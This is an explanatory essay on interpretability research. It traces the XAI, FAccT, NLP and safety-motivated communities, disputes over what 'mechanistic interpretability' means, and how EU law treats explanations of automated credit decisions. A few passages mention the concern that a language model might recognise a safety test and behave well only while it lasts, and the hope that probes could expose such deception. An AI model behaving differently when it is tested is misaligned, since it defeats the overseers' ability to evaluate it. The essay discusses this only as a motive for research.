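# Academic interpretability research and safety-motivated interpretability: disputes, borrowings and convergence

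## Four research communities and the tools they share

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes the weights themselves, so a network can translate a sentence or turn down a loan application without anyone being able to state the rule it followed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

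Four groups have shaped interpretability research, and they took it up at different times and for different reasons: explainable AI researchers, the community around a conference on fairness and accountability, computational linguists who study language models, and people who fear that advanced AI could become dangerous. They share many techniques and some members. Since about 2023 they have also argued in public about who discovered what and whose explanations are worth having.

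### The communities

The abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence, dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Hardly anyone used it for over a decade. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database for the full phrase and found one paper for each year from 2004 to 2006, two for 2017 and 22 for 2018, with rapid growth after that. The growth followed a research programme of the same name from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017), the programme's manager, listed questions a user might ask a machine, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme aimed to produce systems that end users could understand and "appropriately trust" (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA’s Explainable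 Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*). It therefore included user studies, and *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by participants in the programme, stresses that the explanations were for users as well as developers.

In 2016 the European Union also adopted its data protection regulation, the GDPR. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit its "right to explanation" for automated decisions with making XAI a matter of legal compliance. They also complain that the field has never agreed on whom it serves, since some projects address end users, others developers and others regulators. XAI papers appear across machine learning, medicine and human–computer interaction.

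The second community takes its name from the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT). It is concerned with people affected by automated decisions about credit, insurance, parole or immigration, and the conference's organisers ask whether institutions should hand such decisions to computers at all. The conference grew out of workshops, including *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, held in 2014 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The workshop's organisers were already asking how to design "easily interpretable classifiers", meaning programs that sort cases into categories in a way people can easily understand. The first stand-alone meeting took place at New York University's law school in February 2018, and the organisers expected more than 450 people from law, the social sciences and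 computing.

Explanation is a minority interest at FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic, allowing a paper to count under several. Fairness came up in 69% of them and transparency in 26%, with explainability the most common theme under transparency. In the study's map of citations around the conference, the most-cited paper in the explainability cluster introduced LIME, a standard XAI method that explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour close to that case. So FAccT and XAI researchers share a good deal of their reading, even though XAI begins with the user of a system and FAccT with the person the system judges.

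Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, and its interpretability researchers mostly serve other researchers. Older language software relied on categories that people had built in, such as part of speech. Neural networks came without them, which raised the question of what kind of linguistic information the networks capture. Belinkov and Glass (2018) call this question fundamental in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. Jeffrey Elman was already tracing the internal states of a small network word by word in 1991, but the community formed between 2016, when focused studies of linguistic structure in networks began to appear, and October 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop met. The workshop received 75 submissions and more than 600 people signed up, according to its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019),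 in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the subject its own track at its main conference, according to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024).

Safety-motivated interpretability is the youngest of the four. Its members came largely from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often because they believed that language models might one day threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. One worry is that a model may recognise a safety test and behave well only while it lasts. Because this could not be detected from outputs alone, these researchers study the model's internals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that explain single outputs, which address "Why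 did my model make this particular decision?", from mechanistic work, which investigates how a model solves a whole class of problems. They hope mechanistic work can be used, among other things, to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried.

The community formed around work that Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing in 2020, first on image models at OpenAI and then, from 2021, on language models at Anthropic. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in those years. Until mid-2023 most of the research appeared on company web pages, blogs and forums, so the community's size is hard to judge from databases. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 papers for 2024 when they searched for "mechanistic interpretability" together with machine learning, against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn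 that their searches miss the blog posts and relevant work that does not use the label.

People move between these groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has nearly thirty co-authors, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, and several academics who had made their names elsewhere. David Bau of Northeastern University was matching neurons in image networks to visual concepts by 2017, before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard helped develop SmoothGrad, which cleans up saliency maps (explained below), and later co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on how networks might store more features than they have neurons. Atticus Geiger came from Stanford's language research and helped organise a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a machine learning conference. Stephen Casper of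 MIT works on AI safety, has criticised interpretability researchers for weak evaluation, and has published at FAccT on how outsiders should audit AI systems.

### One sentence inside a model

Almost all of these researchers' disagreements concern a small set of objects, which one example can introduce. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is", so its computation must somehow connect the verb to "keys" and not to the nearer noun, "cabinet".

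The model first turns each word into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, which share a design but have different weights. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the sentence, so that the list at "cabinet" can come to carry something about "keys". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the list it received. If h stands for the lists as they enter a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

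h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the list at "cabinet" into probabilities for the next word. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can try to work out how much each part of each layer did for "are".

The neurons are inside the MLP. Each neuron multiplies every number in the incoming list by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. In the simplest case, this function turns negative totals into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any number the network computes between input and output, including the entries in the lists. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input, so "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" produce different activations.

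Barez and colleagues use the word "blue" to illustrate what it would take for a neuron to stand for something. The neuron's activation should be large at "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering it by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related ideas. A "plural subject" neuron would have to pass the same test. Many neurons fail it because they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars.

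So researchers also look at combinations of neurons. Just as a list of three numbers marks a point in three-dimensional space, a list of four thousand numbers marks a point in four-thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. To measure how strongly some activations point along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. With activations (2, −1, 0.5) and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), this gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. A single neuron is a direction with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

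If that sum were high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, the direction would be a candidate feature. The term has no settled definition. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure among the activations, often a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Bereska and Gavves define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which can't be broken down into simpler independent parts, whether or not a human could name them. In older machine learning the word meant a property of the input data, such as a loan applicant's income, and it still does in much of XAI. "Feature importance" in an XAI paper therefore usually means the importance of an input.

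A saliency map shows this kind of importance. For each word in the sentence, the researcher computes how much the score for "are" would change if the numbers representing that word shifted slightly, then shades the words to match. Ideally, "keys" is dark and "cabinet" is pale. The map doesn't show how the layers carried the information from one place to the other. Computer vision researchers developed the method for images, where it marks pixels.

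A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher labels the subjects of many sentences, runs the sentences through the model and records the activations at one layer. The probe is a simple classifier trained on those records. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the subject as plural if the total passes a threshold, so its weights are a direction too. If it does well on new sentences, the activations at that layer contain the subject's number, but the model might not use it. A study of subject–verb agreement that won the best-paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop addressed this problem. As Alishahi and colleagues describe it, Mario Giulianelli and co-workers used a probe to read the subject's number from a language model's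 internal states and, where the probe was wrong, shifted those states in the direction that would have corrected it. The model's own performance improved, which is evidence that the model relies on what the probe had found.

Ablation means deleting a component to see what happens. For example, a researcher might set the output of an attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part, to zero and run the sentence again. If the probability of "are" drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the head mattered for this sentence. If the probability hardly changes, the head may still have mattered, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. This is called the hydra effect.

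None of these results means much without a baseline, a simpler method or control that the new method has to beat. A probe that detects plural subjects 75% of the time does no better than always guessing "plural" if three quarters of the test sentences have plural subjects. A less obvious control is an untrained network. Alishahi and colleagues report that probes could read parts of speech quite accurately from such networks, and they advise caution about what a successful probe proves. A baseline can also be a simpler way of doing the same job, such as editing the prompt instead of the activations to make the model write "is". Orgad, Barez and colleagues, who come from several of these communities, write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that many interpretability papers still lack rigorous comparisons with the alternatives.

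Verb agreement is an example a linguist would choose, while a FAccT researcher would probably first ask what the text was for and whom it could hurt. But the groups share many of their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers were already using probes and studying single neurons before 2020. Safety-motivated researchers originally used the label "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish their work from saliency maps, but they have since adopted gradient-based attribution, the technique behind those maps.

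NLP researchers in particular accuse the safety-motivated community of being insular and reinventing published methods. Safety-motivated researchers reply that much academic work, especially saliency maps, offers weak explanations that leave out the model's internal computation and do little to show whether a model is dangerous.

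## What "mechanistic" means and who counts as doing it

NLP researchers and safety-motivated researchers disagree partly about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. For historical reasons, people have used the term both for a method and for a group of people. In the first sense, anyone who uses the method is doing mechanistic interpretability, whereas in the second, a linguist could run the same experiment as someone at Anthropic and not be doing it.

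### A name to win over sceptics

In the late 2010s, when Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, most machine learning researchers took interpretability to mean saliency maps, and there was growing evidence that many of these maps were unreliable. Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint two posts from 2024 in which Olah recalls a walk with a senior colleague who remarked matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject, and Olah wanted a term that would persuade people like this to consider a different kind of work. Olah also told the story in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a talk to researchers, and invited anyone who agreed with the colleague to discuss it afterwards.

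The work that Olah wanted sceptics to look at began to appear in March 2020, after Olah had moved to OpenAI. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by reading the weights between its neurons. One neuron in a middle layer responds to cars. Strong positive weights connect it to window detectors at the top of the patch of image it covers and to wheel detectors at the bottom. Together, these weights form a rule that a car has windows above wheels. A saliency map of a car photograph would highlight the pixels that mattered but would not show this rule.

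Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features joined by weights. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They tested their understanding of curve-detecting neurons by using it alone to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

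The essay's note on who did what uses the word "mechanistic" and dates Olah's first attempts at this kind of analysis to 2018. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, 2020 slides for a computer vision conference, Olah remarked that interpretability research generally doesn't aim to reverse engineer networks. He described doing so in two steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. His later note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares networks with software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run but people can hardly read. On this account, a trained network is like a binary that never had source code, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to write that code.

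Other people were already using similar words. *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), a notice from CHAI, a safety research centre at Berkeley, announced a forum post that used "mechanistic" nearly two years before *Zoom In*. Filan's later essay, *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, called for mechanistic transparency that would let people judge a system before deployment, using a method that relied on a trusted algorithm and generally not on another machine learning system. In NLP, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis among the works that used "mechanisms" for the algorithms inside a network. Olah contributed the full phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and the contrast with saliency maps.

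### From images to language

That contrast made sense in computer vision, which dominated machine learning in 2020. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML papers that year cited the main vision conference as cited any one ACL conference. Interpretability researchers in vision mostly made saliency maps, so a group that worked out algorithms from the weights was doing something different.

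In 2021, the group turned to language models. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally. They mostly worked with probes, attention patterns, single neurons and the geometry of activations, and some of their evidence was causal. For instance, Elena Voita and colleagues had shown in 2019 that particular attention heads handle syntax. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that Anthropic's work on how pairs of attention heads cooperate went beyond earlier studies of single heads, but they see the newcomers' goals and methods in language as a direct continuation of existing NLP research. The name "mechanistic" was chosen to mark a difference in method, but that difference was small in NLP.

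The definition also grew looser. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote of reverse engineering the detailed computations of transformers. The organisers of a 2024 ICML workshop kept the phrase "reverse engineering" and added that researchers often do it by examining weights and activations. They described examining activations as a way to reverse engineer a model, but many papers have since treated it as enough to count as mechanistic work.

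### Four senses, and four studies to try them on

Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four meanings now in use:

- Narrow technical: research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, meaning the steps by which internal activations turn some part of the input into some part of the output.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations.
- Narrow cultural: any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community.
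- Broad cultural: any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

Methods for studying subject-verb agreement in a language model differ widely. A saliency map shades each word in "The keys to the cabinet" by its effect on the model's score for "are". A linear probe predicts from the model's activations whether the subject is plural. A behavioural test counts how often the model scores "are" above "is" across thousands of such sentences, without examining the model's internals.

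In the remaining study, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported the discovery of induction heads in 2022. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Pemberton" and later reaches "Mrs" again. In an early layer, an attention head adds information about the preceding word to each position, so the position of "Pemberton" now contains information about "Mrs". In a later layer, another head, the induction head, operates at the second "Mrs". It attends mostly to the position with the matching information, which is "Pemberton", and raises the probability of "Pemberton" as the next word. Together, the two heads are the mechanism by which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

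| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | Doubtful: the calculation runs through the weights, but the result describes the input | Depends on who made it | Yes |
| Linear probe | No, unless an intervention shows that the model uses the information | Yes | Depends on who trained it | Yes |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
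| Behavioural test | No | No | Depends on who ran it | Yes, if testing behaviour counts as interpretability |

Saphra and Wiegreffe put induction heads inside the narrow technical sense and behavioural tests outside it. The other entries in the table follow from their definitions. Bereska and Gavves sort interpretability methods into behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic. Under their scheme, a behavioural test, a saliency map, a probe and an induction-head study each fall into a different category, and only the induction-head study counts as mechanistic, which matches the narrow technical column.

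Three of the four entries in the narrow cultural column can't be filled in from a description of the experiment. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL researchers. By this rule, the probes for true and false statements that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2024 are mechanistic work, but the 2018 study of subject–verb agreement by Mario Giulianelli and co-workers is not. Yet Giulianelli's group corrected the model's activations and found that the model improved, which is the kind of causal evidence that the narrow technical sense requires.

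Probes are also the main source of difficulty in practice when deciding what counts as mechanistic. They easily meet the broad technical definition but usually not the narrow one, and they have become common in work labelled mechanistic interpretability. ICML's 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop included posters on probes. Some safety researchers now write "ambitious mechanistic interpretability" when they mean Olah's original project, because "mechanistic interpretability" no longer refers only to that project.

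### Culture and "research taste"

Many newcomers learned the field's vocabulary from *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) by Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The guide opens with a technical definition of the field as the study of how to reverse engineer networks from their learned weights down to algorithms that people can understand. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" from the rest of interpretability in its culture, its "research taste" and its ideas about evidence.

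They find that this led Nanda into an inconsistency. He counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues known as ROME, but he classified the ROME paper itself as not mechanistic. (Others had used patching on neural networks two years earlier.) Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the matching activation from another run. For example, a researcher might take an activation from a run on "The key to the cabinet" and insert it into a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then prefers "is", that activation carried whether the subject was singular or plural. ROME used patching to find where a language model holds particular facts, and then edited the model to change them.

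Nanda's position has some logic, since a paper can use a field's technique for another aim, and editing a model is a different aim from understanding it. But the locating half of Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* is an attempt to find which internal components produce an answer. It is hard to see what technical rule would include the patching and exclude that half of the paper. A rule based on authorship could do so, since two of the four authors, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, were established in interpretability before the new community formed. It is unclear whether Nanda had such a rule in mind.

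Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, was blunter in a 2024 post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. Andreas still couldn't see the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability, and thought it was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". When Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop that November, they used their slides to ask audience members to raise a hand if they identified with the NLP interpretability community, and then if they identified with the mechanistic one, a question that makes more sense about communities than about methods.

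XAI researchers already distinguish model-agnostic methods, such as LIME, which work on any system, from model-specific ones, which depend on the internals of a particular kind of model. The newsletter article *What Is Mechanistic Interpretability* asks why a new term was needed if the work is "only" model-specific interpretability. It explains the term partly by the field's goals and methods and partly by its origins, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe on the origins.

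### Stricter definitions

Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller and others who study causality in networks have proposed a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation should trace a complete causal path from the model's input, through its internal activations, to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this would exclude most of the mechanistic community's early work, including the work on induction heads. A complete account of induction heads would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern in the text, and how it gets from attending to the earlier word to predicting it.

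Nanda's glossary, on the other hand, gives induction heads as an example of an "end-to-end" circuit. The disagreement is over how much of the surrounding computation an explanation can leave out and still count as complete, not over what the two heads do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a more elaborate proposal in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they require a mechanistic explanation to meet four conditions.

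Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be model-level, meaning that it explains the model itself rather than a larger system that contains it. A chatbot is such a system because it adds a way of choosing words from the language model's probabilities, and often instructions, tools or other models. Someone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out is explaining the system, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count this as mechanistic interpretability.

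The explanation must be ontic, a term they take from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. An explanation that only helps people predict or picture what the network does is "epistemic" and doesn't qualify. They give the example of Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained how networks learn using the "efficiency" of competing circuits, which is a hypothesised measure rather than a component of the network.

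Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be causal-mechanistic, with a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. Hot weather and ice cream sales rise together, but the correlation alone doesn't explain how one produces the other. They also exclude explanations by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and explanations by general law.

And it must be falsifiable, as Olah and colleagues had asked of circuits in 2020.

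Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of representation explains why a linear probe fails the causal-mechanistic condition. They hold that activations must meet three criteria to represent a property, such as a plural subject. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property, for example by inserting activations from a plural sentence into a singular one and getting the model to treat the subject as plural. A successful probe establishes that the information is present, but testing the other two criteria requires interventions.

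Induction heads do much better, although Saphra and Wiegreffe's two gaps count against them too if "continuous" means that nothing is missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may have the best reply to this objection. They argue that how detailed an explanation should be depends on what someone wants it for. A person who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less detailed account than a person who has to guarantee its behaviour. If so, nobody can call a causal path complete without first stating a level of precision, and the end-to-end definition is less strict than it looks until its advocates specify that level.

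The four conditions are the clearest technical boundary available, but they partly reflect the field's history. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the causal-mechanistic and ontic conditions as necessary to what researchers in the field do. They say of the model-level condition that one could well imagine a causal approach to whole systems, and, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, they call the field's concentration on models a "historically contingent fact". They also mention an older view that a science is simply whatever its scientists do. This view is a serious one and is close to the narrow cultural sense, but it gives a newcomer no way of telling whether a given experiment belongs.

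### What depends on the label

Whether a piece of work is called "mechanistic" doesn't change its experimental results. If everyone adopted Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, induction heads would still continue patterns, and a probe that detects plural subjects would be just as accurate.

The label does affect how people interpret the results. "Mechanistic" suggests that a researcher has found how a model does something. A reader who sees a probe described this way may suppose that the model uses the information the probe detected, when the researcher has shown only that the information is present. Before about 2024, people in AI safety who hoped that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive model usually meant full reverse engineering. A probe that flags suspicious activations takes much less work and has different weaknesses, so its success or failure is poor evidence about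 whether reverse engineering could expose such a model.

Nanda's career shows how broadly the term "mechanistic interpretability" is now used. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse engineering for work that it can check on concrete tasks with current models. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, about becoming "a big convert to probes", which are simple and boring and work. The team is still a mechanistic interpretability team, although some of what Nanda now recommends isn't mechanistic by the narrow technical definition, which hardly matters for safety if the probes do their job.

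Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made the dangers of advanced AI one of its main causes, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people about to start doctorates which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers looking for grants, students or supervisors therefore have good reason to describe work they were already doing in the new terms. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this is how the broad cultural sense came about. Their evidence is informal, mostly social media posts and the existence of the grants. It makes the incentive plausible but doesn't show how many people changed their vocabulary because of it, or whether using the word helps a grant application. In 2024, Nanda was pleased that people with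 no connection to effective altruism had started using the term.

The boundary between the communities, if not the word "mechanistic" itself, can indirectly affect results. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relies on them may never see the earlier NLP literature. In 2023 Belinkov complained that a prominent paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Besides denying earlier researchers credit, such omissions are a scientific problem, because a method can look impressive only because it was compared with weak baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe doubt that a shared name will fix this. They think it makes the field look more united than it is while the two communities continue to duplicate each other's research.

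## Explaining a decision to the person affected, and examining a model for safety

The word "interpretability" also covers work with different purposes. An XAI researcher may try to tell someone why a bank refused them a loan, while a safety researcher may try to find out, before a company releases a language model, whether the model has picked up an aim that its makers never intended. Some of the friction between the two groups comes from judging methods meant for one purpose by the needs of the other.

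### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the rule below, counting income and debts in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50.

score = 2 × income − 5 × debts + 5 × years in current job

Marta earns €30,000 a year, owes €5,000 and has spent one year in her job. She scores 60 − 25 + 5 = 40, and the bank turns her down.

A feature attribution divides responsibility for the score among the inputs. It needs a point of comparison, because Marta's income can only have lowered her score relative to some other income. When a rule adds up weighted inputs, the usual method is to subtract the comparison value of each input from Marta's value and multiply the difference by that input's weight. SHAP, a well-known attribution method, gives the same answer for a rule like this if it treats the inputs as independent.

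| | Income | Debts | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's values and score | 30 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Average applicant | 36 | 4 | 3 | 67 |
| Marta's attribution against the average applicant | −12 | −5 | −10 | −27 |
| Average first-time borrower | 31 | 3 | 2 | 57 |
| Marta's attribution against the average first-time borrower | −2 | −10 | −5 | −17 |

Compared with the average applicant, Marta lost more points through her income than through either of the other inputs, but compared with the average first-time borrower, she lost most of her points through her debts. Both calculations are correct, and the scoring rule doesn't determine which comparison the bank should use.

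A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Marta is ten points short, so the bank could tell her, "With an income of €35,000 you would have been accepted." This needs no comparison group, and anyone who can run the rule can check it by entering that income. But she would also have been accepted with debts of €3,000, with three years in her job, or with a combination such as €2,500 more income and €1,000 less debt. Software that searches for the "smallest" change needs a setting for how many euros are equivalent to a year of employment, and somebody at the bank chooses that number.

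### What European law requires

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A firm may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which left room for doubt about whether people had a right to one.

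The EU Court of Justice settled the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The authority enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing more.

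CK went to the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months. The Vienna judges asked the EU court how much of this the law required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU found that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result in their case. The firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not use them. For credit profiling, the court added, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result,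 which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's.

Credit agencies can't avoid responsibility just because the lender makes the final decision. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the same court had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

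So Marta's bank could probably satisfy the GDPR with the sentence about €35,000, if it also made clear which of her data it had used. The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy for banks that use LIME, because LIME reports the weights of a simpler model that only approximates their procedure.

A newer right covers some decisions in which a person makes the final choice. The AI Act's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, and it must seriously affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant it. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, notes that assessing people's creditworthiness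 is a high-risk use.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the day the Act became generally applicable, and Article 86 still applies from that date. But in July 2026 the EU published amendments that postpone the rules on high-risk systems, including those that classify a system as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. The Council of the EU (2026) blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it depends on a classification that has not yet taken effect. A refused borrower probably can't rely on the article before December 2027.

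Even then, some borrowers may miss out. The amended AI Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market at that point only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A private bank that kept its old scoring system unchanged could argue that Article 86 never applies to it. According to *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, people may spend several more years dealing with high-risk systems without the protections they were due to get in August 2026.

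The GDPR may change as well. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member governments agreed their position on proposals to simplify data protection rules in October. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study whose authors think the European Commission's original proposal would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work, so weaker rules could also harm people outside banking.

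### Who chooses the explanation

Marta's bank has an interest in which true explanation she hears. Suppose it worries that counting years in the current job disadvantages women returning from maternity leave, and that somebody may sue. It can compare Marta with first-time borrowers, which makes her debts the main reason, or send her the counterfactual about income. Both explanations are accurate, but neither draws attention to years in the current job, the input a lawyer would want to examine.

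*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, which Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg presented at FAccT in 2022, distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model has no reason to deceive herself and can compare the results of several explanation methods. A lender and a rejected applicant have conflicting interests, and the lender chooses the method, its settings and the basis for comparison. For realistic models the methods often disagree, and there is no agreed correct answer that would expose a self-serving choice. Bordt and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanations can't deliver the transparency lawmakers wanted, and that lawmakers should state their aims more directly and look for other ways to achieve them.

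The 2025 ruling addresses part of this complaint. In CK's case, a firm gave an account that seemed to contradict its own decision, and the judges held that it must explain how it reached the result it actually used. They also gave regulators and courts a way to get past claims of trade secrecy. But a firm can obey the ruling and still choose the most convenient of several true counterfactuals. Lawmakers could limit this choice by requiring firms to disclose every single-input change that would have reversed the decision. Marta would get a list of three. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs, however, might have no single-input change that reverses the decision, and a vast number of combinations that do.

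Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather remove the need for such explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead. Rudin also disputed the common belief that simple models must be less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as income and debt.

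Marta's bank already uses the kind of model Rudin recommends. If it published the three weights, she could work out every counterfactual herself, without trusting the bank's choice of comparison. She would also see that time in the job counts, and could ask whether it should. The Court's objection to formulas concerns complex ones, so a short rule with a sentence or two of explanation might well satisfy it. Banks have reasons to resist, since a published rule would reveal commercial information and applicants could arrange their affairs to suit it, but these reasons concern the bank's interests and don't make the post-hoc explanation more reliable.

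Rudin's advice doesn't extend to language models, as she acknowledges in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas et al., 2026), an ICML paper co-written with Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and others. They prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build a language model that way and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

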